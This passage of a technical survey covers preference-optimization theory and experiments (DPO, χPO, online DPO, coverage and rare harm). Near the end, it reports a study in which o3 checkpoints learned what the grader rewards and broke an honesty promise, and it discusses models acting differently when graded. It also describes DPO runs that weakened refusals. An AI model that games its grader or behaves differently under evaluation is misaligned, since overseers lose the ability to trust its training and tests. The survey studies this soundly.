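This protection depends on the members disagreeing. If they all learned from comparisons in which a general explanation beat a refusal, they might all rate detailed instructions for a weapon even higher, and the worst case would be wrong too. To guard against a bias toward long summaries, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets of the data with different amounts of that bias. A developer worried about harm would similarly have to know in advance which mistakes the members should disagree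 about. Adding more members doesn't fully solve the problem. Fisch and colleagues warn that if the family is too rich, every change scores badly with at least one member, so the policy stays almost identical to the reference model.

For training, they replace the worst-case problem with a distillation loss plus a forward KL penalty, which requires no samples from the policy. They also add this penalty directly to DPO. The penalty equals the earlier likelihood term up to a constant, with the reference model as the baseline. In the three-response example, the combined loss is lowest when the harmful response keeps its reference probability of one in 1,000, which rules out policy D.

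The forward KL penalty is much less effective against a reward model that overrates an unseen response. Zhao and colleagues point out that this penalty stays finite even for responses that the reference model never gives. Moving a small probability $p$ to such a response raises the penalty by about $\beta p$ and the estimated reward by $p$ times the response's estimated advantage. At $\beta = 0.1$, a mistaken advantage of 0.2 is enough to make the move worthwhile. They therefore make the reward estimate itself pessimistic rather than relying on the penalty alone.

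### Failure without convexity

Swapping the maximum and the minimum is valid if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Liu and colleagues describe the conditions they need as mild, and linear reward models meet them. Huang and colleagues call convexity unrealistic for language models, since the average of two neural networks' outputs is not generally the output of a third network of the same kind. They prove that DPO plus a likelihood term can fail without convexity.

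In a one-prompt version of their example, the reference model gives a common response half the time, and this response earns a reward of 0.5. Two other responses are rare, each with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One earns 1 and the other earns 0. A fourth response has the remaining probability and also earns 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, which differ in the rare response that earns 1.

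With a large dataset, there is about a 13% chance that no pair includes either rare response. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. The likelihood term doesn't distinguish between them, because the two resulting policies are identical except that the rare responses swap roles, and the reference model gives both responses equally often. Training may therefore select the wrong reward function.

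With 1,000 pairs and β = 0.05, the wrong choice leads to a policy that gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. The common response falls from 50% to 4%, although the data cover it well. If the learner could also consider the average of the two reward functions, the likelihood term would select it, and the policy would give the two rare responses a combined 0.2% of the time.

Increasing the weight on the likelihood term doesn't help. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example and prove that the shortfall stays above a fixed constant for every weight if β is at most $1/(2\ln n)$. For larger β, the shortfall is at least of order $1/\ln n$, a lower bound that shrinks very slowly with more data.

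If a family of reward models contains only the two reward functions in this example, the best policy for either one has a worst-case score of about −0.6 after the KL penalty, while the reference model scores 0. Picking the best policy for one member is therefore not the same as solving the worst-case problem, unless the family is convex.

This is a worst case, with only two candidate reward functions and an unlucky tie. A large network may well approximate the average of two reward functions it can represent, so the failure could be uncommon in practice. Even so, no one can cite the theorem for DPO plus a likelihood term as a guarantee for a real language model.

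### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose a different loss, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). In place of the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$, it uses the link function

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The function $z + \log z$ is the derivative of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$, which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty provides the pessimism. Used alone, it can push some responses' probabilities to exactly zero, and the implicit rewards of those responses then can't be recovered from the policy. Adding the KL penalty with any positive weight prevents this.

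To see why the chi-squared part is pessimistic, let $s$ be the typical error (the root mean square) in reward differences between the reference model's responses. For a policy with mean ratio $C$, the average reward error can be about $s\sqrt{C}$. The chi-squared penalty is about $\beta C$, and for every $C$

$$s\sqrt{C} - \beta C \le \frac{s^2}{4\beta}.$$

The chi-squared penalty therefore limits how much error remains, whichever policy training produces. With $s$ and β both 0.1, at most 0.025 remains. In the earlier example, the policy raised harm from one in a million to 1%, with a mean ratio of about 101, and the reward model could overrate it by about 1. On the same scale, the chi-squared penalty is about 10, while the KL penalty is only about 0.008 and would cancel almost none of this error.

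The rest of the proof uses the fact that the trained policy is the best one under its own implicit reward minus the penalty. The main theorem states that, with a suitable β, the policy's average reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of true rewards, $C^*$ is the comparison policy's mean ratio, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. $V$ bounds the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt. Only the comparison policy needs coverage. The best β depends on $C^*$. A developer who doesn't know $C^*$ can use a default β, but then $C^*$ replaces $\sqrt{C^*}$.

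The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the guarantee much weaker on a reward scale where some harms are far worse than others. If $R$ rises from 1 to 3, the same guarantee needs $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as many pairs, even before counting any increase in $V$. The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a response with a reward lead of five wins 99.3% of comparisons and one with a lead of eight wins 99.97%, so telling these leads apart takes hundreds of comparisons or more. Viano and colleagues report a conjecture that no offline method can avoid the exponential factor using rankings alone.

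### How a loss on pairs can restrain unseen responses

Like the SquaredPO loss, the χPO loss depends only on the difference between two values for each pair, so very harmful policies can minimize it too. In the three-response example at β = 1, one such policy gives the helpful, evasive and harmful responses probabilities of 0.071, 0.029 and 0.900. Policy D, which minimizes the DPO loss, has nearly the same probabilities.

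The two losses differ in how much better the harmful response would have to be, compared with the helpful one, to justify a policy that gives it 90% of the time:

| Loss | Implied reward advantage, β = 1 | Implied reward advantage, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.7 | 0.84 |
| χPO | 909 | 91 |

The harmful response's ratio is 900. DPO uses the logarithm of this ratio, while χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. At β = 0.1, DPO's harmful policy implies a reward advantage smaller than the one-unit gap between the helpful and evasive responses, so a reasonable limit on rewards would not exclude that policy, but it would easily exclude χPO's harmful policy.

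The bound $V$, which the theorem assumes for all responses, is therefore what protects against the unseen response. Huang and colleagues note that developers could remove every policy that violates this bound, but that doing so may be difficult in practice. They instead clip the difference in implicit rewards within each data pair to between $-2R$ and $2R$, and write that this allows $V$ to be measured and controlled.

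This is true only for responses in the dataset. In the example, the one compared pair has a difference of exactly one unit, so the clipping never takes effect, and the harmful policy remains a minimizer. A network's design doesn't rule out such policies either. The network can make a 200-token response 900 times as likely by raising each token's probability by only about 3.5%. The guarantee for χPO therefore depends on a property that its training loss doesn't enforce.

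A developer can enforce the bound by training an explicit reward model, clipping its output for every response, and optimizing the policy against it with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this version that doesn't depend on $V$. This version needs no new labels, but the standard optimization method samples from the policy during training.

χPO did well on average quality in a small experiment. Huang and colleagues tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At a standard setting, χPO and DPO performed essentially the same, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons. With β cut to a tenth and four passes over the data instead of one, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO fell to 0.5%. The chi-squared link made training more stable here, but these win rates don't measure rare harm. Viano and colleagues, however,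 found that adding chi-squared regularization to their own method could make it numerically unstable, which is unsurprising when the probability ratios are for whole texts.

### Ratio caps and harm limits

When rewards are bounded, a short argument gives the cap on the optimal policy's ratios. Some response must have a ratio of at most 1, and at a ratio of 1, $\phi$ is 1. If rewards span a range of $R$, no other response can have a $\phi$ more than $R/\beta$ higher. The largest ratio $z$ therefore satisfies

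$$z + \log z \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this cap and the KL penalty's cap of $e^{R/\beta}$ are both tight up to constants. At $R/\beta = 10$, where the caps are 11 and about 22,000, they limit harm under the tuned policy as follows:

| Harm under the reference model | Limit with chi-squared penalty | Limit with KL penalty |
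|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.011% | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0011% | 2.2% |

In an earlier example, a bounded reward model that wrongly preferred the harmful response made the KL optimum harmful 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 1.0%, which is still about ten times the reference rate.

### General preferences

All these guarantees assume that each response has a hidden reward. If preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, there may be no best response. A common goal is then a policy that no challenger beats more than half the time.

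Huang and colleagues prove that covering this policy is not enough. They construct two problems in which the data cover it with a ratio of at most 2. For every offline method and every amount of data, the learned policy in at least one of them has an expected error large enough that a challenger would beat it at least 53% of the time on average. This happens because an unseen response might beat everything in the data. If preferences came from a hidden reward, a pessimistic learner could assume that this response is bad, but here the learner has to prepare for it as an opponent.

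In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) show that pessimism isn't necessary in this setting. With a KL penalty, a plain estimate of the preferences gives an error that shrinks like $1/n$ instead of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of earlier pessimistic methods. However, the data must cover the target policy against every possible challenger. Earlier work had shown that this stronger coverage is necessary for games of this kind. This condition is hard to meet for rare harm, because the possible challengers include harmful responses that are missing from the data.

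### Sharper rates

Pessimism can also achieve the $1/n$ rate when there is a hidden reward and raters score single responses. For one prompt, Ji and colleagues prove that the shortfall in average reward minus the KL penalty is at most about

$$\frac{A\,C^*}{\beta n}$$

once $n$ is large enough, where $C^*$ is now the largest ratio of the optimal policy. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no offline method can do much better in the worst case. With less data or a weaker penalty, the rate returns to $\sqrt{AC^*/n}$. Zhao and colleagues prove a $1/n$ rate for the forward KL penalty as well, again with coverage of only the optimal policy.

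For reverse KL, the faster rate can give a tail guarantee. The shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the optimal one, so a small shortfall also keeps their rates of harm close. With three responses, $C^*$ = 2 and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a shortfall of one in a million requires about 60 million scores, compared with six trillion at the slower rate. The KL divergence is then at most 0.00001 nats. If the optimal policy is harmful once in a million times, the learned policy is harmful at most about eight times in a million.

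The bound is useless for whole texts because $A$, the number of possible responses, is then enormous. Zhao and colleagues replace $A$ with a measure of how complex the set of candidate reward functions is. This requires the set to contain a function that gives the correct reward for every response, including harmful ones.

### The costs of caution

The χPO theorem concerns average reward, so a policy with a small shortfall can still produce rare, severe harm. Pessimism also doesn't protect against harm that the reference model already produces often. The data cover such responses well, so a pessimistic method penalizes them little for uncertainty. If raters prefer these responses, for example because the harm isn't obvious, the method will make them more likely.

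Caution also reduces helpfulness, because a pessimistic method can't distinguish a rare excellent response from a rare harmful one without data on them. Suppose the best answer to a difficult question has a reference probability of one in 1,000. With a cap of 11, the tuned policy can give it at most 1.1% of the time. For it to become the usual answer, the cap would have to be nearly 1,000. A harmful response with a reference probability of one in a million could then rise to almost one in 1,000, and a harmful response as common as the best answer could become the usual one.

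## Proofs for sampling from the model during training

Sampling from the policy during training can supply the data on rare responses that a pessimistic method lacks. How much this helps depends on how developers use the samples, and researchers call at least three different procedures "online".

### Three meanings of "online"

HyPO, the hybrid method from Song and colleagues, samples from the model only to measure its KL divergence from the reference model, so the samples need no labels. This is enough to rule out policy D. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, adding an accurately measured KL penalty to the DPO loss keeps the harmful response's probability between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on the penalty's weight. But the penalty would limit an equally rare excellent response just as much, because it doesn't depend on quality.

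Standard RLHF scores its samples with a reward model fitted to the offline pairs. The policy can move toward responses that appear in no pair, but its only guide there is the reward model's extrapolation. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classifies this as offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm trains against a learned model instead of collecting new evidence. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that on-policy sampling cannot create information, and that passing the data through a reward model can only lose it.

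Swamy and colleagues find that the best-supported explanation for why RLHF often beats offline methods is a gap between generation and verification. If judging a response is simpler than writing one, the data may be enough to learn a good judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. This should help with harm that is easy to recognize, but it can't correct a reward model that is wrong about unseen responses. Xiong and colleagues warn that reward models often perform poorly on responses unlike their training data.

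In online DPO, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a person or another model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Under policy D, about 18% of these pairs would compare the harmful response with one of the other two, so a competent rater would quickly expose the problem. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who repeat this cycle about once a week with crowdworkers. In many experiments, however, the labels come from a fixed reward model, so labeling new pairs does not correct the mistakes that model learned from its training data.

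### Why online DPO converges faster

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes online DPO for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features with length at most 1, and $\theta$ is a vector of weights with length at most $R$. Setting all weights to zero gives the reference model. The theory assumes that the ideal policy $\pi^*$ has this form, with weights $\theta^*$, and that the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

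In this paper, a sampler covers the target with constant $C$ if, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the features under the target is at most $C$ times their variance under the sampler. The smallest such $C$ is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the sampler. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coverage constant among policies whose weights lie within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, so a policy close to the target covers it well.

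The lower bound applies to any learner that has only $n$ labeled pairs from the reference model. In the proof, each response has its own feature, the possible targets are all nearly uniform, and the reference model makes a response exponentially rare, so $C(R)$ is about $e^R$. For every learning method, when $n is large, the expected KL divergence from target to learned policy is at least about $C(R)/n$ for at least one of these targets. Getting within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target's weights therefore requires on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs.

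In each round, the online algorithm draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, obtains labels, and minimizes the ordinary DPO loss on the new pairs alone. The loss uses the original reference model in every round. Some versions of online DPO replace it with the latest policy, which compounds the effect of the reward. After $K$ perfectly solved rounds, the policy in those versions is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing β by $K$. For rewards between 0 and 1, two rounds at β = 0.1 would then raise the cap on probability ratios from 22,000 to 485 million.

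To see why the original version converges quickly, suppose that the current weights are within $r_k$ of the target's. Fitting DPO to $n$ fresh pairs makes the policy's predicted preferences accurate on the responses it has just sampled. Because rewards are bounded, accurate preferences imply accurate reward differences. Coverage transfers this accuracy to the target's responses, multiplying the squared error by at most $C(r_k)$. If the target's features vary enough in every direction, accurate rewards also imply accurate weights. The new distance therefore satisfies

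$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \xi\, C(r_k),$$

where $\xi$ shrinks like $1/n$, apart from a logarithm. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Here is how the bound falls with $R = 3$, batches large enough that $\xi = 0.005$, and the worst-case coverage $e^{2r}$:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.42 |
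| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

After this the distance levels off at about 0.076, and only larger batches can lower it further. If all the pairs came from the reference model, the coverage constant would stay at 403, and by the same bound, reaching that distance would take about 345 batches.

The paper's introduction puts the online requirement at $C(R)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs, which suggests that extra accuracy is almost free. The full corollary is less generous. Apart from further logarithms, the requirement is

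$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Only the cost of poor coverage grows logarithmically, while the ordinary statistical cost still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $R = 10$ and $C(R) = 22{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the comparison looks like this:

| Distance ε | KL at most | Pairs needed offline | Pairs needed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
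| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 220 million | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 22 billion | 100 million |

The omitted constants are large. One factor alone is about 2,800 when the reward scale β*R* is 1.

Online DPO also needs every batch, including the first, to contain at least about $C(R)$ pairs. With less data it can fail, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Their example has two responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With some fixed probability, the better response is never sampled in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, so it is never labeled, and every policy that online DPO produces in those rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, with one pair per round, that is about 134,000 rounds.

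### What fast convergence would mean for rare harm

Suppose that the target never gives a harmful response and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ does so with probability $p$. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{1-p} \;\ge\; p.$$

So a KL divergence of one millionth of a nat limits the probability of a harmful response to one in a million. This is far stronger than the earlier bound for staying close to the reference model, where even 1 nat allowed 12% of responses to be harmful. The KL divergence must be tiny, but fast convergence could make it that small. The target also need not be perfectly harmless. If it gives a harmful response once in a billion times, the limit on $p$ rises only to about 1.01 in a million.

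The policies in this theory satisfy an even stronger bound. If two policies' weights differ by a distance of $\varepsilon$, no response to any prompt is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one as under the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this factor is 1.22, so the learned policy would be at most 22% more likely than the target to give a harmful response, on every prompt and for every kind of harm. This would be an excellent tail guarantee, since it requires only the accuracy in the first row of the table.

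The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions about features. One assumption is that the target's features have variance at least $\lambda > 0$ in every direction, and the required batch size grows like $1/\lambda$. If each response has its own feature, a response with a small probability $p$ under the target has almost no variance in its own direction. With three responses, $\lambda$ is at most about $1.5p$. A target that gives the harmful response one time in a million therefore has a $\lambda$ of at most 0.0000015, and a target that never gives it has $\lambda = 0$, so the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption therefore either excludes targets with very rare harm or requires enormous batches.

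Shared features can avoid this. If the target in the earlier two-feature example splits its probability evenly between the refusal and the general explanation, the variance in the one direction that matters is 0.125, even though the detailed instructions never appear. But the theory then relies on the same extrapolation to the instructions that went wrong for nerve agents. If the danger of the instructions has its own feature, learning that feature's weight again requires samples that show the feature.

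### A designed sampler

The same paper offers a way to drop the assumption. Half of the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which developers calculate from the features before training. This distribution follows G-optimal design, a classical method of choosing samples to minimize the largest prediction uncertainty over all possible responses. For preference data, the design must cover differences between responses to the same prompt, so developers find a design for each prompt and then decide how often to use each prompt.

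When each of three responses has its own feature, the design samples them equally often, so raters see the harmful response in a third of the designed samples, however rare it is under the policy. Two rounds are enough, since the first produces a policy that covers the target well and the second reaches the desired accuracy. With β*R* held constant, the number of pairs grows like $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no factor for coverage or for $\lambda$. The final error is averaged over responses drawn from the target, but an intermediate step in the proof also bounds the ratio between the learned policy's probability and the target's for every response.

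This removes the difficulty with rare responses, but the developers need a feature map that captures every relevant kind of harm, and they must be able to produce responses with unusual combinations of features. They also need to solve a design problem for each prompt. If each possible text has its own feature, $d$ equals the number of possible texts, which makes the guarantee useless.

### The counting limit

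Without such a design, we can learn about a response only after the policy happens to sample it. If a response has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. As in testing a finished model, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about $3/p$ samples, or 3 million for a response with a probability of one in a million. Doing this for each of 10,000 prompts would take 30 billion samples, unless labels on some prompts also teach the policy about others. If a response appears only once, a rater has only one chance to judge it.

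Success also weakens the signal. Kim and colleagues show that one DPO gradient step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the policy predicts. In on-policy sampling, the frequency in the data is just the policy's own probability. If the gap stays roughly constant, each sample lowers $\ln p$ by an amount proportional to $p$, and after $n$ samples

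$$p_n \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + cn},$$

where $c$ depends on the gap and the size of the steps. Take $c = 1$ and a starting probability of one in 1,000. The first thousand samples cut the probability in half, but reaching one in a million takes about a million samples, and reaching one in a billion takes about a billion.

A more aggressive optimizer could push a response down much further after a single rejection, but the response still has to be sampled first. If its probability is $p = 1/n$, there is a 37% chance that $n$ samples never include it. The labels would then be the same whether raters would have praised or condemned the response, so no method that relies on those labels alone can guarantee that it is suppressed. Unaided sampling can therefore control harmful responses only down to a probability of roughly $1/n$.

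Above that level, sampling is a useful safeguard. If training accidentally makes a harmful response more common, a batch of 10,000 samples has a 95% chance of including it once its probability reaches 0.03%. This works best if the policy changes slowly. When β is small, a single update can raise a response's probability from far below that level to far above it. The next batch would reveal the jump, but no batch follows the last update, so developers need to sample the finished model separately.

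### Searching for rare responses

Developers can also search for harmful responses deliberately. If human testers, or a model trained for the task, can elicit a particular harmful response once in 100 attempts, about 300 attempts will probably find it, even if the policy would otherwise give it only once in a million responses. If the developers then put it in 1% of the training pairs, the learning signal no longer shrinks as the policy gives the response less often, because the size of a DPO step depends on how often the response appears in the data. They can also calculate the probability of that exact text from the policy's token probabilities, without waiting for it to appear.

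A failed search for harmful responses proves little. A thousand unsuccessful attempts show that this searcher rarely finds harm, but the policy may produce a kind of harm that the searcher never looks for. Calculating the probability of one harmful text doesn't give the combined probability of its many variants.

Exploration bonuses automate part of the search by rewarding the policy for trying unfamiliar responses. The method from Xie and colleagues, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

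$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model. Minimizing this moves probability away from the reference model's usual responses. It is nearly the pessimistic loss from the previous section with the sign of the extra term reversed. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy without requiring good coverage from the initial model, under conditions on how hard the problem is to explore.

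Not every bonus has this effect. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine an earlier design that favors reward models under which the best KL-regularized policy would score highly. They prove that it leads to the same policies as having no bonus. One reason is that adding a constant to every reward raises the bonus without changing any comparison or the resulting policy. When several other divergences replace KL, the bonus pulls the policy toward the reference model. In their experiments, a corrected bonus shifted sampling toward responses that the reference model rarely gives.

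Even a bonus that works directs the search toward the wrong responses if the aim is to prevent harm. These methods are optimistic, meaning that they try uncertain responses that might be excellent. They may sample harmful responses in the process. But once the data show that a response can't be among the best, there is no reason to find out whether it is merely unhelpful or catastrophic, and tail risk depends on that difference.

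Xiong and colleagues come closer to a search for harm by using two samplers. The first is the policy they want to improve, and the second chooses responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the first. The second sampler can produce terrible responses without affecting the final policy's quality, but it must stay within a limited KL divergence of the first, which may exclude the rarest harm. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out that maximizing such uncertainty bonuses exactly can be intractable even with few states and known dynamics, and proposes randomized exploration instead.

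*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) combines online DPO and exploration bonuses with an explicit constraint. It limits how far the policy can violate the constraint, and the limit doesn't depend on the coverage of an initial dataset. This is closer to what safety requires than a bound on reward alone. But one term in the limit scales like

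$$\sqrt{\frac{|X|\,|Y|}{K}},$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and $K$ is the number of rounds. With one prompt and three responses, 300 rounds bring the square root down to 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, so the bound is no help for ordinary text.

### Dependence on the judge

All of this assumes the judge recognizes harm. The convergence theorem for online DPO requires an exact judge, and with any other judge the policy converges to that judge's preferences instead. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also analyzes a version that replaces labels with scores from a reward model. Scores contain no random labeling noise, so the error falls faster, like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But more samples can't lower it below the reward model's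 own error.

Occasional mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Suppose that the judge prefers the harmful response to the helpful one in a fraction $e$ of comparisons. Given enough labels, DPO multiplies the odds of the harmful response relative to the helpful one by

$$\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1, a judge who makes this mistake 40% of the time still cuts the odds of the harmful response to less than 2% of their starting value, but one who makes it 60% of the time raises them 58-fold. The serious danger is therefore a kind of harmful response that the judge consistently misjudges, such as harmful advice that sounds expert. On-policy sampling makes this problem worse, because each round produces more of the harmful response and the judge approves it again. With offline data, the same response might have stayed rare because nobody compared it with anything.

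A policy may also learn what the judge rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite descriptions of what the grader rewards. Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

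A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to what the grader rewards as training went on. The experiment used reinforcement learning and implanted beliefs in one family of models, so it doesn't show that online DPO has the same effect. But online DPO also trains a policy repeatedly on a judge's verdicts, so it is worth testing for this effect.

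This kind of behavior would undermine the counting argument too. Three million harmless training samples put an upper limit on the rate of harm only if the policy behaves the same way when no grader is present. If it responds to signs that a grader is scoring it, prompts with those signs are effectively different from prompts without them, and the training samples include only prompts that have the signs. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied training prompts may not solve this, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader can earn the same reward as one that does what its developers intend.

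## Experiments on where probability goes during offline training

The proofs show that offline training can raise the probability of unseen responses, but not whether it usually does. To find out, researchers have trained toy policies with few enough possible responses to track the probability of every one, and language models, where they can track only some responses.

### Tests with a handful of responses

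In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised an uncovered response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same data also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept them unlikely and learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty.

So DPO does use the freedom that the proofs describe, at least sometimes. But one highlighted case doesn't tell us how often this happens.

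*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar task with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appear in the data. The eight seen responses started at a probability of 0.12 each, leaving about 0.02 for each unseen one. Early in training, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the unseen ones became more likely.

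Yan and colleagues then lowered the starting probability of the preferred responses, the rejected responses or both to 0.02, to imitate pairs written by another model. The unseen responses gained least when all seen responses started at 0.12. The probabilities must sum to one, so lowering all eight seen responses to 0.02 leaves 0.42 for each unseen one, and this constraint may explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues also warn that the toy model exaggerates the effect, because it trains on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, while developers typically make one pass over a real dataset.

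### Displacement from a single pair

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments each use one prompt, which asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and two one-word answers. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single pair of answers, with β at 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair.

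| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
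| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

These are the largest falls between any two training steps, so the preferred answer's probability may have partly recovered by the end of training. The size of the fall is a poor measure of harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but mostly to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. Gemma's "No" lost much less, but some of that went to the opposite answer.

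The opposite answers gained probability when the two compared answers were close in meaning. The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, the unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO on a single pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. If the two answers are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the difference can point toward a token with a different meaning.

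Here is a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors. The first number measures how affirmative a word is, and the second how emphatic. "Never" is more negative and more emphatic than "No", so $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$ is (1, −1), and training adds this to $h$:

| Answer | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 90% | 62% |
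| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −4 | 9% | 0.8% |
| Yes (unseen) | (2, 0) | +2 | 1% | 37% |

This is a success by DPO's measure, because "No" went from 10 times as likely as "Never" to 74 times as likely. But the direction from "Never" to "No" also points toward "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ were fixed and only the token vectors could change, training on a single pair of one-word answers would never lower the preferred answer's probability. The displacement here therefore comes from parameters that all the answers share, which is why a calculation that gives each response its own adjustable score can look much safer than a real network.

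### Training that weakened refusals

The same thing happened in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more of the unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. They sampled two responses to each request from each model and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

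Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and they fell similarly on test prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another, much as it might learn to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

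Razin and colleagues sampled these pairs from the model they were about to train, which normally gives offline data the best coverage it can have. This didn't help on prompts where both samples happened to be refusals, because the data for those prompts still didn't include the harmful response.

### Filtering pairs by similarity

From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. For each response, add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts its tokens, and call the sums $S^+$ and $S^-$. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

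$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

A high score means that the two responses look alike to the model. Computing it takes one pass over the data, with no training.

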